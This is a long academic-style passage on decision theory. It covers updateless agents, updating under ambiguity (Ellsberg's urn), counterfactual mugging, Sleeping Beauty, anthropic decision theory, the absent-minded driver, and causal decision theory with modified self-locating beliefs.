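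Under Savage's sure-thing principle, if two options lead to the same result whenever some event E doesn't happen, a person's preference between them shouldn't depend on what that result is. We can then define her preference after learning that E happened as the preference she had beforehand between options that differed only if E happened. Siniscalchi cites Ghirardato for the result that this definition and the sure-thing principle are together equivalent to the combination of dynamic consistency and consequentialism.

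If someone maximizes expected utility, the shared result adds the same amount to both options, so it doesn't affect how she ranks them. She therefore carries out her earlier preferences by ranking the options under her posterior, as in the doctor's case.

Only a credence of 15.4 per cent after a positive test would keep the doctor to her plan at every price. Suppose she moved to 10 per cent instead. Before the test, she would have planned to pay 12 cents after a positive result for a ticket worth a dollar if the patient is ill. At 10 per cent, she would turn the ticket down. Any other wrong credence would also make her abandon her plan at some price between that credence and the correct one.

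An observer can therefore infer a Bayesian posterior from choices that meet all these conditions. The person who pays Omega violates consequentialism, because she pays for the sake of $10,000 that she can no longer receive. She may still have the right posterior, but the observer can't use Ghirardato's result to infer it from this payment.

### Ellsberg's urn

People can also violate these conditions when nobody is predicting them. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn holding 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. When a bet pays $1 if the ball drawn is a colour the bettor named, people typically prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow".

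No probabilities fit both preferences, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse. These people seem to be avoiding ambiguity, or uncertainty about the odds. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) modelled them as having a set of probability distributions and judging each bet by whichever is worst for that bet. In this urn, red has a probability of 1/3, black has some probability *p* between 0 and 2/3, and yellow has 2/3 − *p*. A bet on black or yellow wins with probability 2/3 whatever *p* is, while a bet on red or yellow wins with probability 1 − *p*, which could be as low as 1/3.

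Now suppose the bettor automatically wins if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, someone tells her so, and she then chooses between red and black. Her worst-case chances of winning are as follows.

| Bet if the ball isn't yellow | Before the draw | After hearing "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 2/3 | 0 |
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Beforehand, she plans to bet on black. The fewer black balls there are, the more yellow ones there must be, so she is protected either way. Once she hears that the ball isn't yellow, she loses this protection. There may be no black balls, so she switches to red.

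If yellow loses instead of winning, her initial plan is to bet on red. But after "not yellow" she faces the same choice in both games, a dollar on red or a dollar on black. Consequentialism requires her to choose the same bet in both, while dynamic consistency requires her to follow her initial plans, which differ. Siniscalchi's title refers to the fact that a theory can have any two of consequentialism, dynamic consistency and full freedom in how it represents attitudes to ambiguity, but not all three.

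The switch can cost her money. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, describe someone who doesn't foresee the switch. She can take a free ticket on "red or yellow" or pay a cent to play the first game. She pays the cent because she intends to bet on black. If the ball isn't yellow, she switches to red, so she ends up with the free ticket's winnings minus a cent.

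Someone who foresees the switch would rather not hear whether the ball is yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that a statistician who turned down free data like this should be embarrassed. Siniscalchi replies that the statistician avoids the information only because remaining ignorant is her only way to commit herself. If she could fix her responses in advance, information could never hurt her, because she could always plan to ignore it. His *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (2011) shows which preferences over decision trees lead people to plan around their own future choices in this way.

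An updateless agent doesn't need to avoid the information, because she carries out her best plan anyway. Free information can't make that plan worse unless someone treats her differently for having it.

### Keeping the plan by changing the beliefs

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, keep dynamic consistency and give up consequentialism. Their agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of her distributions, and which ones she keeps depends on her plan and the options she had. In the game where yellow wins, she drops every distribution on which the urn has fewer than 15 black balls. On the rest, red and black each have a chance between 1/3 and 2/3 after "not yellow". Betting on black is then as good as betting on red in the worst case, so she can follow her plan to bet on black. She can make black strictly better by dropping a few more distributions. In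 the game where yellow loses, she drops nothing and bets on red.

Giving red and black an even chance in both games would avoid this, since she would then be willing to follow either plan, but Hanany and Klibanoff show that it fails once she has a third option. Suppose she can also take a sure 60 cents after hearing "not yellow". This doesn't change either plan beforehand. But she will turn down the 60 cents for a bet on black only if every distribution she has kept makes black at least 60 per cent likely. In the other game, every distribution she has kept must make red at least 60 per cent likely, so she has to draw opposite conclusions from the same announcement.

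The difference can be much smaller. In *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (2008), Hanany and Klibanoff consider people who dislike ambiguity but don't always look at the worst case. Suppose such a person thinks it equally likely that the urn has 20 black balls or 40. Conditionalizing on "not yellow" would make her 41.7 per cent confident that there are 20 black balls. Under their rule, with one degree of ambiguity aversion, she ends up 45.9 per cent confident if yellow loses and 37.6 per cent confident if yellow wins. Her probability for red is about 50.7 per cent in the first game and 49.3 per cent in the second.

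Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that these are no longer beliefs in economists' usual sense. We can ask an expert how likely something is, but it would be silly to ask one what our tastes should be. They argue that this difference between beliefs and tastes means something only if people update on facts alone. Hanany and Klibanoff's agent changes her view of the urn to suit her plan, and her plan depends on what she would have won on a yellow ball. Al-Najjar and Weinstein ask, "Why let a state irrelevant to your present situation affect your decision?"

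They also show that she takes account of sunk costs. Suppose each winning bet pays $10, and yellow wins only if she pays a fee before the draw. If the fee is $3, she pays it and then bets on black. If it is $4, she keeps her money and bets on red. Once a ball that isn't yellow has been drawn, the fee can't affect which bet is better, but her choice still depends on whether she paid it. Hanany and Klibanoff's rule also can't help her decide, because she has to work out her best plan before she knows which distributions to keep.

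Siniscalchi thinks the fee is a distraction because it only determines which plan is best. The decision-maker would behave the same way if she were in either game without having paid. He replies to the charge of distorting beliefs by saying that the whole purpose of the approach is to make later preferences depend on the earlier plan. In his view, Al-Najjar and Weinstein have shown that they dislike this but haven't shown that it is irrational.

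He shares some of their discomfort, though, and finds an example of his own more troubling. Suppose the urn holds 30 red balls and at most 30 black ones. Under one version of Hanany and Klibanoff's rule, if yellow loses, the agent keeps all her distributions after learning that the ball is not yellow, so she still finds the odds ambiguous. If yellow wins and she planned to bet on black, she keeps only the distribution with 30 balls of each colour, so she no longer finds the odds ambiguous. Ambiguity is supposed to come from a lack of information, but she has the same information in both games.

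### Beliefs as prices

In *Dynamic consistency, valuable information and subjective beliefs*, Galanis (2021) infers people's beliefs from what they are willing to trade. Each possible state has a security that pays $1 if that state occurs. Someone who already holds some combination of these securities may not want to trade at certain prices. Following earlier work, Galanis scales those prices to add up to 1 and calls them the person's subjective beliefs at that holding.

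Before the draw, a cautious bettor who has the same amount of money whatever colour comes up buys a ticket on red for less than 1/3 of a dollar and sells one for more. She won't trade tickets on black at any price between 0 and 2/3 of a dollar. If she hears "not yellow" and conditionalizes all her distributions, she stops trading tickets on red at prices between 1/3 of a dollar and a dollar. Her prices show how uncertain she is about the urn, which a choice between two bets would not.

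Galanis doesn't assume consequentialism, so a person's preferences after learning something can depend on what she chose earlier. He also weakens dynamic consistency to the following condition. Suppose two options pay the same unless E happens, and she likes the one she has at least as much as every mixture of the two. After learning E, she must still like it at least as much as the other option. Galanis proves that this condition characterizes Bayesian updating of the beliefs revealed by her trading. An observer can therefore find Bayesian updating in some people who violate consequentialism, provided he compares options that differ only within the observed branch. Paying Omega and refusing don't meet this requirement, because they lead to different amounts of money after heads.

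### Carrying over value from other branches

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel for agents that can't settle on a single distribution, handles the urn without dropping any distributions. The agent attaches a constant to each distribution, representing utility it counts on from elsewhere. To judge an option, it adds each distribution's constant to the option's expected utility under that distribution and takes the lowest total. When it observes E, it removes each distribution's weight on states outside E and increases the constant by the utility those states would have contributed. It then rescales the totals without changing their order.

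In the game where yellow wins, a distribution that gives black probability *p* keeps weights of 1/3 on red and *p* on black after the agent learns "not yellow", and its constant becomes 2/3 − *p*. Betting on black scores *p* + (2/3 − *p*) = 2/3 for every *p*. Betting on red scores 1/3 + (2/3 − *p*) = 1 − *p*, which is 1/3 at worst. These scores are the same as before the draw, so the agent bets on black as planned. In the game where yellow loses, the constant is 0. Betting on red then scores 1/3 and betting on black scores *p*, which is 0 at worst, so the agent bets on red.

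Apart from the final rescaling, the weights on red and black are the same in both games, and only the constants differ. This avoids the complaint that the agent changes its view of the urn to suit its plan. But the agent still uses payoffs from a branch it has ruled out, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein would presumably dislike. Defenders answer that designers judge learning algorithms by the prior, so an algorithm should keep following the plan that was best under the prior.

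If the agent has only one distribution, the constant is the same for every bet and makes no difference. Rescaling then gives ordinary conditionalization.

### Why Omega is different from the urn

Someone who bets on black after learning "not yellow" and someone who pays Omega after tails both consider payoffs they can no longer get. Neither could choose as she does if she remembered only her posterior. MacAskill could ask either of them Al-Najjar and Weinstein's question about irrelevant states.

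But in the urn game, if the ball is yellow, she wins whether she would have chosen red or black. This payoff matters to her only because she judges each bet by its worst-case distribution, which depends on everything the bet might pay. If she settled on one distribution, the yellow payoff would cancel and she would satisfy consequentialism. Settling the odds doesn't help with Omega, since everyone already agrees that the coin was fair. Her response to tails changes what she gets after heads, so that payoff can't cancel.

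The economists' axioms don't apply to this choice. Hanany and Klibanoff's version of dynamic consistency compares only plans that have the same payoffs outside the event learned. Paying Omega and refusing have different payoffs after heads, so someone could satisfy this axiom, maximize expected utility and still refuse to pay. She would violate dynamic consistency only in the broader sense of not carrying out the plan she had preferred.

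The reasons for commitment also differ between the two cases. Al-Najjar and Weinstein see nothing embarrassing about binding yourself when this influences an opponent, but ambiguity alone provides no such reason. Omega does respond to what she would do, which gives her a reason to bind herself before the toss but leaves open what she should do if she hasn't.

They suspect that people make Ellsberg's choices because they are used to dealing with opponents who can manipulate the odds. If someone who knew the bettor's plan had filled the urn to make her lose, her caution would make sense, and the bet would become a predictor problem. Siniscalchi doubts this explains the experimental results, since people of many ages and backgrounds make the same choices.

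For an observer interested in beliefs, the main difference is that the bettor facing ambiguity has no single posterior, while the person facing Omega is certain of tails. On the bettor's full set of distributions, the probability of red after "not yellow" ranges from 1/3 to 1. Siniscalchi points out that plans distort beliefs in this way only under ambiguity. People with definite probabilities can let a branch they have ruled out affect their choices and still agree about how likely everything is.

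Hanany and Klibanoff mention a rule of this kind in their 2008 paper, which Mark Machina and David Schmeidler proposed for people who have definite probabilities but don't evaluate risks by expected utility. After learning E, such a person ranks an option by how much she would have liked it beforehand, combined with what her plan would have given her outside E. This is equivalent to updating her beliefs by Bayes' rule and changing her attitude to risk. So an agent that violates consequentialism can consistently have Bayesian beliefs, as the conciliatory view says of updateless agents.

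### Bets that reveal the posterior

An observer can infer an updateless agent's posterior from her bets only if those bets don't affect anything outside the branch the agent has observed. An isolated bet meets this condition, so after seeing tails she would pay up to a dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin landed tails. Small changes to the offer can make her price a misleading measure of her posterior, even though she is just as certain about the coin.

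| Offer after tails | The most she would pay |
|---|---|
| A ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails | $1.00 |
| The same ticket, but after heads Omega charges the price to anyone who would have bought it | $0.50 |
| The same ticket, but after heads Omega gives 30 cents to anyone who would have bought it | $1.30 |

The first price matches her posterior. In the second case, buying the ticket at price *c* is worth 0.5 × (1 − *c*) − 0.5 × *c* = 0.5 − *c* under her prior, so the price matches her prior. The third price is more than the ticket could pay. If the observer knows how much buying changes her payoff after heads, he can multiply that change by her prior odds of heads against tails and subtract the result from her price. With a fair coin, this reduces the $1.30 to $1. If he doesn't know the change, he can't tell whether her price reflects an odd belief or a side payment.

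Bets can also mislead an observer in transparent Newcomb, because a person's posterior depends on her own policy. After seeing a full box, someone who takes only that box would pay nothing for a ticket that pays $1 if the predictor has made a mistake, while someone who takes both boxes would pay up to $1. An observer who didn't know their policies might think they disagreed about how reliable the predictor is, even though both think it is right 99 per cent of the time.

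An agent's response to better information can also reveal how she updates her beliefs. Whitmeyer (2024) studies updating rules under which more information never leaves an agent worse off in a decision problem. When there are more than two possible states, the only continuous rules in a broad class with this property are Bayes' rule and holding the same belief whatever happens. People who think updateless agents ignore their evidence imagine them following the second rule. But an agent following that rule never gains from information, whereas an updateless agent does better at Dai's urn by watching the draws. Within Whitmeyer's class, if an agent never loses from information and gains from it in some isolated problems, an observer can conclude that she is using Bayes' rule.

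Even isolated bets reveal an agent's credences only if a dollar is worth the same to the agent in every state. Otherwise, different combinations of probabilities and utilities could explain the same bets. Bets also can't distinguish an agent that calculates posteriors from one that looks up the same prices in a stored table. If beliefs are whatever best explains choices, both agents have posteriors. Someone who thinks a belief has to be a state inside the agent would need to know how each agent arrives at its prices to tell whether it has them.

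## Which posterior to hold when one's own location is uncertain

An updateless agent can keep her ordinary posterior only if there is one. In the cases so far, the prior and the observation usually determined it. But an agent can be unsure what day it is, or which of several identical copies she is. People who agree about her prior and what she sees still disagree about what these self-locating beliefs should be.

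### Sleeping Beauty

The best-known example is Sleeping Beauty. In Armstrong's (2017) version, from *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, experimenters toss a fair coin and put Beauty to sleep on Sunday. They wake her on Monday without telling her the day, and put her back to sleep that evening. If the coin landed heads, they never wake her again. If it landed tails, they give her a potion that erases her memory of Monday and wake her on Tuesday, again without telling her the day. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

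Halfers answer 1/2 because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up whatever happened, so waking up gives her no evidence about the coin. If it landed tails, today is as likely to be Monday as Tuesday, which makes her 75 per cent confident overall that it is Monday.

Thirders answer 1/3. Beauty could be waking on Monday after heads, on Monday after tails or on Tuesday after tails. She can't tell these apart, and over many repetitions they happen equally often. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) gives the general formula, which divides the chance of reaching a particular point by the expected number of times the agent will be at a point that looks the same to it. For Monday after heads, that is 0.5 / 1.5 = 1/3.

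Conditionalization doesn't decide between the halfer and thirder positions. Suppose Beauty learns that it is Monday. If she is a thirder, conditionalizing moves her probability of heads from 1/3 to 1/2. If she is a halfer, it moves from 1/2 to 0.5 / 0.75 = 2/3, which is strange, because the experimenters don't need the result until Monday night and could toss the coin then. Armstrong describes three claims that all seem right but can't all be true: that heads has a probability of 1/2 when she wakes, that it still does when she learns it is Monday, and that she should conditionalize.

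Frequencies do not settle the question either, because they depend on whether one counts awakenings or runs. In 1,000 runs of the experiment, Beauty wakes about 1,500 times. If she always guesses tails, she is right on about 1,000 of those awakenings but in only about 500 of the runs.

### Betting odds without a posterior

An updateless agent can work out how to bet without settling any of this. Suppose that whenever Beauty wakes, a machine offers her a ticket that costs *x* pounds and pays £1 if the coin landed tails. On Sunday, she considers the policy of buying it. After heads she buys one ticket and loses *x*. After tails she buys two and gains 1 − *x* on each. The policy is worth

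0.5 × 2(1 − *x*) − 0.5 × *x* = 1 − 1.5*x*,

so she should buy at any price below about 67 pence. These are the odds of someone who thinks heads has a probability of 1/3.

Suppose instead that the experimenters honour only one ticket per experiment, however many she buys. The policy is then worth 0.5 × (1 − *x*) − 0.5 × *x* = 0.5 − *x*, so she should buy only if a ticket costs less than 50 pence, which matches a halfer's odds. Both calculations use the probability of the coin as of Sunday, and neither uses a probability that today is Monday.

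The earlier argument that updateless and updateful agents agree in ordinary problems doesn't cover this case, because it assumed that an agent makes each observation at most once in any history. After tails, Beauty makes the same observation twice and responds to it twice. For the same reason, the most she would pay for a ticket is a poor guide to her credence. If all tickets count, that price also depends on whether she takes into account the ticket she buys on the other day.

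| How she evaluates buying | Halfer | Thirder |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: counts only the ticket in front of her | £0.50 | £0.67 |
| Evidential: counts every ticket she would buy | £0.67 | £0.80 |

A causal thirder and an evidential halfer both pay the amount given by the Sunday calculation. Armstrong points out that such agents generally make the same decisions, so an observer can't infer their credences or their decision theory from their choices.

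This also limits what we can learn from losing bets. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a problem with the same structure, in which someone with a halfer's beliefs accepts a bet that wins $1.10 after heads and loses $1 after tails. If he is offered the bet every time, he is equally likely to win $1.10 or lose $2, for an average loss of 45 cents. An evidential halfer would count both losses after tails and decline. The loss comes from combining a halfer's credence with a causal evaluation, so it doesn't show that the credence is wrong.

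*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) supports this caution with a case that has three awakenings and no coin, where nobody disputes the correct credences. Even there, a causal decision theorist can choose what looks best at each awakening and end up with less overall. Since this can happen with correct credences, a bad overall result is weak evidence that someone's credences are wrong.

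### Anthropic decision theory

Armstrong develops the Sunday calculation into a general theory, anthropic decision theory. He thinks probability is the wrong tool for questions about which copy one is, so he tries to find the right decision using only the ordinary probabilities of each possible world, the agent's utilities, and the links between her decisions and those of her copies.

Armstrong starts with three principles. First, an agent can commit herself to a future decision, unless by then she will have forgotten the commitment or have different preferences. Second, how a problem came about makes no difference, so newly created copies should decide as they would if a single earlier person had planned for them. Third, if two situations offer the same possible combinations of decisions, with the same utilities for each agent, the agents should make the same decisions in both. Armstrong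 admits that a causal decision theorist could object to the third, since it assumes that copies decide together.

What Beauty should pay then depends on what she cares about. If she gives all her winnings to some cause, two winning tickets are twice as good as one, and she pays up to 67 pence. If she cares about the average welfare of her waking selves, two wins on different days are no better than one, and she pays up to 50 pence. If she also includes other people in the average, the most that she would pay is

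(2 + 2*n*) / (4 + 3*n*) pounds,

where *n* is the number of other people. With nobody else it is 50 pence, with ten others it is about 65 pence, and with a large population it approaches 67 pence. Halfers face a matching difficulty, because their probabilities depend on which observers they count as relevantly like themselves. Armstrong suggests that the choice of whom to count is really a choice of whom to care about.

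Selfish agents are harder to classify. Suppose the experimenters create one person after heads and two after tails, and each person cares only about herself. If she identifies herself with one particular body, she should pay up to 67 pence, because after heads there is an even chance that she never exists and so loses nothing. If she also identifies with whichever identical person exists after heads, she should pay up to 50 pence. The disagreement is therefore about what selfishness means rather than about the coin. Matolcsi also concluded that the odds people accept in such cases depend on how they value experiences they will forget.

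For agents who aren't identical, Armstrong introduces self-confirming linkings. A linking is a restriction on the combinations of decisions that two agents might make, and it is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. Suppose each waking Beauty spends her winnings on the same cause, but has an independent 50 per cent chance of liking the ticket's colour enough to value it at an extra 5 pence. If the price is below about 67 pence or above about 72 pence, they can safely believe that they will decide alike. Between those prices, a Beauty who believed this would buy only if she liked the colour, so the two might decide differently. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, and maximizes expected utility given that linking.

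Armstrong calls this the anthropic version of updateless decision theory. He recommends it for the gains it makes possible, without claiming that it is the ideal theory of rational choice. It is also more compatible with holding posteriors than his remarks about probability suggest. In a footnote, he says that one can state the theory using various probability assignments and update them in the usual way, which he takes to show that none of them is fundamental. This also means that a follower of the theory may hold any of these assignments, provided she evaluates her options in a way that fits the one she holds.

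The theory makes Nick Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher seem less strange. Physicists are about to test whether the universe holds a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. Before the test, the philosopher reasons like a thirder and offers odds of a trillion trillion to one on the larger number. If philosophers like him are equally common in both universes, and he cares about their total winnings, a policy of offering these odds makes sense because so many more of them would win in the larger universe. He doesn't need to claim to know the test's result. If he cares about their average winnings, he should bet at even odds.

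Commenting on Dai's proposal in 2009, Yudkowsky wrote that, taken at face value, it amounted either to accepting the self-indication assumption, the rule behind the thirder's answer, or to rejecting anthropic reasoning entirely. He imagined a coin that puts you in a red room if it lands tails. If it lands heads, one copy of you wakes in a red room and a googolplex of copies wake in green rooms. You find yourself in a red room. A halfer would be almost certain of tails, since hardly any of the copies after heads see red. But an updateless agent would bet as if the chance were 50 per cent, because exactly one person is in a red room either way. Yudkowsky called this a "huge bullet to bite" and said it wasn't yet clear to him how to interpret the algorithm's behaviour "in any epistemic terms".

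Armstrong's results suggest why it was unclear. The even odds are right for an agent who adds up the winnings of all her copies. An agent who averages them would hardly mind if one copy in a googolplex lost a bet, so she would pay almost a pound for a ticket on tails. Updateless choice commits an agent to the self-indication assumption only when combined with a view about how much each copy matters.

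### The absent-minded driver

In Sleeping Beauty, an updateless agent can avoid choosing a posterior. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a case in which having one seems to do harm. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he drives past both, he has to spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

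He can't plan to take only the second exit, but he can plan to continue with some probability *p* whenever he reaches an intersection. The plan is worth

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

This is highest when *p* is 2/3, which gives 4/3. Always continuing is worth 1, and always exiting is worth 0.

Now he reaches an intersection. If he follows his plan, he always reaches the first one and reaches the second on two-thirds of his trips. By the thirder's rule, his credence that this is the first is 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 3/5. He reconsiders which probability to use from here on, on the assumption that he will use the same one if he comes to another intersection. His expected payoff is

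3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*p*).

The first bracketed term is the value of having both intersections ahead of him, and the second is the value of having only the last one. The sum is highest when *p* is 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 at his original 2/3. This seems to give him good reason to exit more often, but using 1/3 on every trip would lower his average payoff from 4/3 to 1. He wants the same things as before, and he has learned nothing surprising, since he knew in the bar that he would reach an intersection.

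The mistake is in the evaluation, not in the credence of 3/5. Suppose he raises his probability of continuing by a small amount *e*. At the first intersection, he gains 2*e*, because continuing is worth 2 on average and exiting is worth 0. At the second, he loses 3*e*, but he gets there only two-thirds of the time, so the average loss is also 2*e*. The gain and the loss cancel, as they should at the best plan. When he reconsiders both intersections at once, however, exiting looks better than it is because he counts the loss at the second one twice, once when he imagines he is at the first and looks ahead, and again when he imagines he has already arrived.

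The calculation changes if he evaluates only the choice in front of him and assumes that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other intersection.

| Action now | If this is the first intersection (3/5) | If this is the second (2/5) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0 | 4 | 8/5 |
| Continue | 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 | 1 | 8/5 |

The driver is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that, in general, an agent who has thirder beliefs and treats his choices at other moments as fixed never has a reason to deviate from the best plan. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) call Piccione and Rubinstein's analysis questionable and argue that, although the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, there is no paradox or inconsistency.

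*The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), by the same three economists, argues that absent-mindedness can change probabilities even when no new information arrives. The passenger is in a car that has a 1/2 chance of leaving the road at each of two exits. At the start, he should assign a probability of 1/4 to the car passing both. If he later finds himself at an exit and doesn't know which, the thirder's rule gives 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. The probability rises because longer journeys include more moments at which he might ask himself the question. So the driver's change of mind about where he is need not be irrational, and he can hold such a posterior without planning to act on it.

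The driver can't hold just any posterior, though. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a rule like the halfer's, which keeps the probability of each complete trip as it was in the bar and divides it equally among the intersections on that trip. Under the best plan, this makes the driver 2/3 confident that he is at the first intersection. If he then holds his choice at the other intersection fixed, continuing is worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so he will want to continue every time. If he instead changes *p* for both intersections and lets his beliefs change with it, he gives every complete trip the same probability as he would have in the bar, so he repeats the calculation he made there and arrives at *p* = 2/3. As with Beauty's tickets, each posterior supports the best policy when paired with the right method of evaluation.

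Piccione and Rubinstein had no firm view on how to resolve the paradox. They found it natural to hold the other choice fixed in some cases but not in all. They pointed out that in Savage's theory, a state of the world doesn't depend on what the agent does, whereas being at the second intersection depends on having continued at the first. But they had no doubt that committing to the best plan beforehand is right.

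The choice of posterior matters least for the updateless driver. He can be 60 per cent confident that this is the first exit, and tell a passenger so, while still following the plan he made in the bar. He needs the plan because the calculation in the table makes him indifferent between exiting and continuing, so it would permit him to exit every time.

### Beliefs that recover the best policy

The driver can evaluate his options purely causally, using a posterior, and still endorse the plan that was best beforehand. This offers some hope to critics who want choices to follow current beliefs. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask whether the same is possible in problems with predictors and look-alikes. "CDT" is causal decision theory, and the "ex ante optimal policy" is the one with the highest expected utility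 beforehand, given what each policy is evidence for.

They begin with the original Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor works by simulating you. You can't tell whether you are the real person or the simulation, so you give each a credence of 1/2. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If you are real, it costs you $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better by

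0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500,

and a causal decision theorist takes it. This assumes that the simulation cares about what the real person receives.

Sometimes it matters which self-locating beliefs the agent holds. Suppose the predictor is only 75 per cent accurate. Cooper and colleagues model this as a coin toss: after tails the predictor simulates the agent, and after heads it fills the opaque box at random. A halfer then thinks the chance that she is in a simulation is 1/4, and a thirder thinks it is 1/3. If the transparent box holds $1,000, both take only the opaque box. If it holds $400,000, the expected value beforehand is $750,000 for taking one box and $650,000 for taking both. A causal thirder still correctly takes one box, because 1/3 × $1,000,000 is more than 2/3 × $400,000. A causal halfer takes both, because 1/4 × $1,000,000 is less than 3/4 × $400,000.

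The same idea changes the analysis of counterfactual mugging. If Omega predicts people by simulating them being told "tails", then someone who hears "tails" may be in a simulation that Omega is running after heads. Her credence in heads should be 1/2, so paying has the same expected value under her current beliefs as under the prior. An updateful agent who cares about her real counterpart's money would pay. When we said that the person facing Omega could be certain of tails, we assumed that she could rule out being in a simulation.

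Most predictors and look-alikes don't obviously run simulations, so Cooper and colleagues ask when an agent can reason as though they did. Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins. Dorothea chooses once. Theodora chooses twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea loses 2 by cooperating and gains 3 if Theodora cooperates. She thinks that if she cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora will cooperate at each awakening with probability

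F(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

Theodora would behave exactly this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea at each awakening and copied the majority five times out of six. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so by the thirder's rule Dorothea is 6/7 confident that she is a simulation. With this credence, causal decision theory allows her to follow the best policy, which is to cooperate about 88 per cent of the time.

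This construction works only if the formula for the other party's behaviour is a polynomial that one can write without negative coefficients. It can't represent a twin who always cooperates if Dorothea decides by tossing a fair coin and never cooperates if her choice is certain. However many times the twin simulated a coin-tossing Dorothea, the simulations would sometimes all make the same choice, and the twin couldn't distinguish this from certainty.

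Cooper and colleagues have three ways around the restriction. One is to use a series of models with more and more simulations, which can approximate any continuous relationship between the agent's policy and the other party's as closely as we like. For every such series, some sequence of policies that causal decision theory allows approaches the set of best policies. Another way is to let the simulations depend on the policy the agent expects to follow, and to require only that they reproduce the effects of small departures from it. This works whenever the relationship is differentiable, meaning roughly that its graph has a slope everywhere.

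Their third way, "Generalised Generalised Thirding", does without simulations and also needs a differentiable relationship. It gives every dependant (anything whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy) a weight *ρ* for how strongly its behaviour responds to small changes in that policy. The agent's credence that she is in situation *s* is

P(*s*) = *ρ*ₛ × N(*s*) / Σ *ρ*ₜ × N(*t*),

where N(*s*) is the expected number of times that *s* occurs, *ρ*ₛ is the weight of whoever acts there, and the sum runs over all the situations *t* in which she might be. If every weight is 1, this is the thirder's rule. The agent also needs a rule for translating her action into the dependant's, since a twin might respond to her cooperation by cooperating only more often.

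For this theory, and for both the exact and the local simulation models, Cooper and colleagues prove that causal decision theory allows a policy exactly when no small shift towards any action would raise its expected utility, as calculated beforehand. The best policy always meets this condition, but bad ones can too. In the twins' case, always defecting meets it, and so does cooperating about 36 per cent of the time, which is the worst policy available. Dorothea's expected utility beforehand is about 2.19 under the best policy, about 2.08 if she always defects and about 1.68 under the worst policy. If she expects to follow the worst policy, her modified beliefs give her no reason to change, whereas an updateless agent would compare all three and choose the best.

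There are also problems that no reasonable self-locating beliefs can solve. Suppose a predictor pays a large prize only to people who choose an action with a probability of exactly 1/2, and the action also earns a small bonus. The best policy is to randomize, but a causal decision theorist will do so only if she is indifferent between taking the action and not taking it. The chance that she is the real person gives her a reason to take the bonus, so the chance that she is part of the prediction has to give her an equally strong reason not to. If her beliefs achieve this balance for a bonus of $1, they can't also achieve it for a bonus of $2, unless her beliefs about where she is depend on how much money is at stake.

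Cooper and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for relationships that aren't continuous. It covers every theory that gives some credence to being each exact copy that might exist, and no credence to being in a situation that has no chance of occurring. They also show that the result requires their assumption that the agent and her dependants randomize independently each time they act.

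### Whether these are still beliefs

If a predictor actually runs simulations, a person who thinks she may be in one has an ordinary belief about where she is. Halfers and thirders will disagree about what probability she should assign to being in a simulation, but her belief responds to evidence about how the predictor works, and she would have reason to hold it even if she had no decision to make.

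This is harder to say when nobody is running simulations. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that behaves exactly as she does. They also don't let her adjust her beliefs to suit her utilities, which rules out the crudest kind of wishful thinking. But they say they are looking for beliefs that "*justify* good policies", and several features of these beliefs reflect that purpose.

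The problem doesn't determine the agent's credences about her own location. If a model with one simulation fits a predictor, then a model with a hundred simulations also fits, provided the predictor ignores all but one of them. Switching to the second model lowers the agent's credence that she is real from 1/2 to 1/101. In a second version of the twins' case, Dorothea takes a drug that might make her choose at random, and Theodora cooperates at both awakenings exactly as often as the drugged Dorothea does. The methods give very different answers about who Dorothea is.

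| Method | Credence that she is Dorothea |
|---|---|
| Approximation with 1,000 simulations at each awakening | 1/2,001 |
| Local model with one simulation at each awakening | 1/3 |
| Generalised Generalised Thirding, with the weights that Cooper and colleagues choose | 1/6 |

All three posteriors support the best policy, which is to cooperate every time. But they can't all be good estimates of the probability that she is Dorothea, and nothing she could learn about herself or Theodora would favour one over another. Halfers and thirders also disagree about a number, but each side thinks the other's number is wrong.

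The beliefs can also conflict with what she sees. Cooper and colleagues point out that if the twins wear shoes of different colours, and each gives credence only to being someone in shoes like her own, causal decision theory may no longer allow the best policy. They therefore let an agent give credence to being someone who would see something different from what she sees. Suppose Dorothea sees that her shoes are red and knows that Theodora's are blue. If she conditionalizes on this, she concludes that she is Dorothea. If she instead reported a credence of 1/6 to a prison guard who needed to know which twin she was, she would mislead him.

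It therefore seems better to regard these numbers as weights for evaluating choices than as beliefs about where she is, even though they obey the rules of probability. A causal decision theorist can use them to endorse the best policy, but only if she gives up the ordinary posterior she wanted her choices to follow. An updateless Dorothea can cooperate for the sake of the same policy while remaining certain that she is Dorothea.

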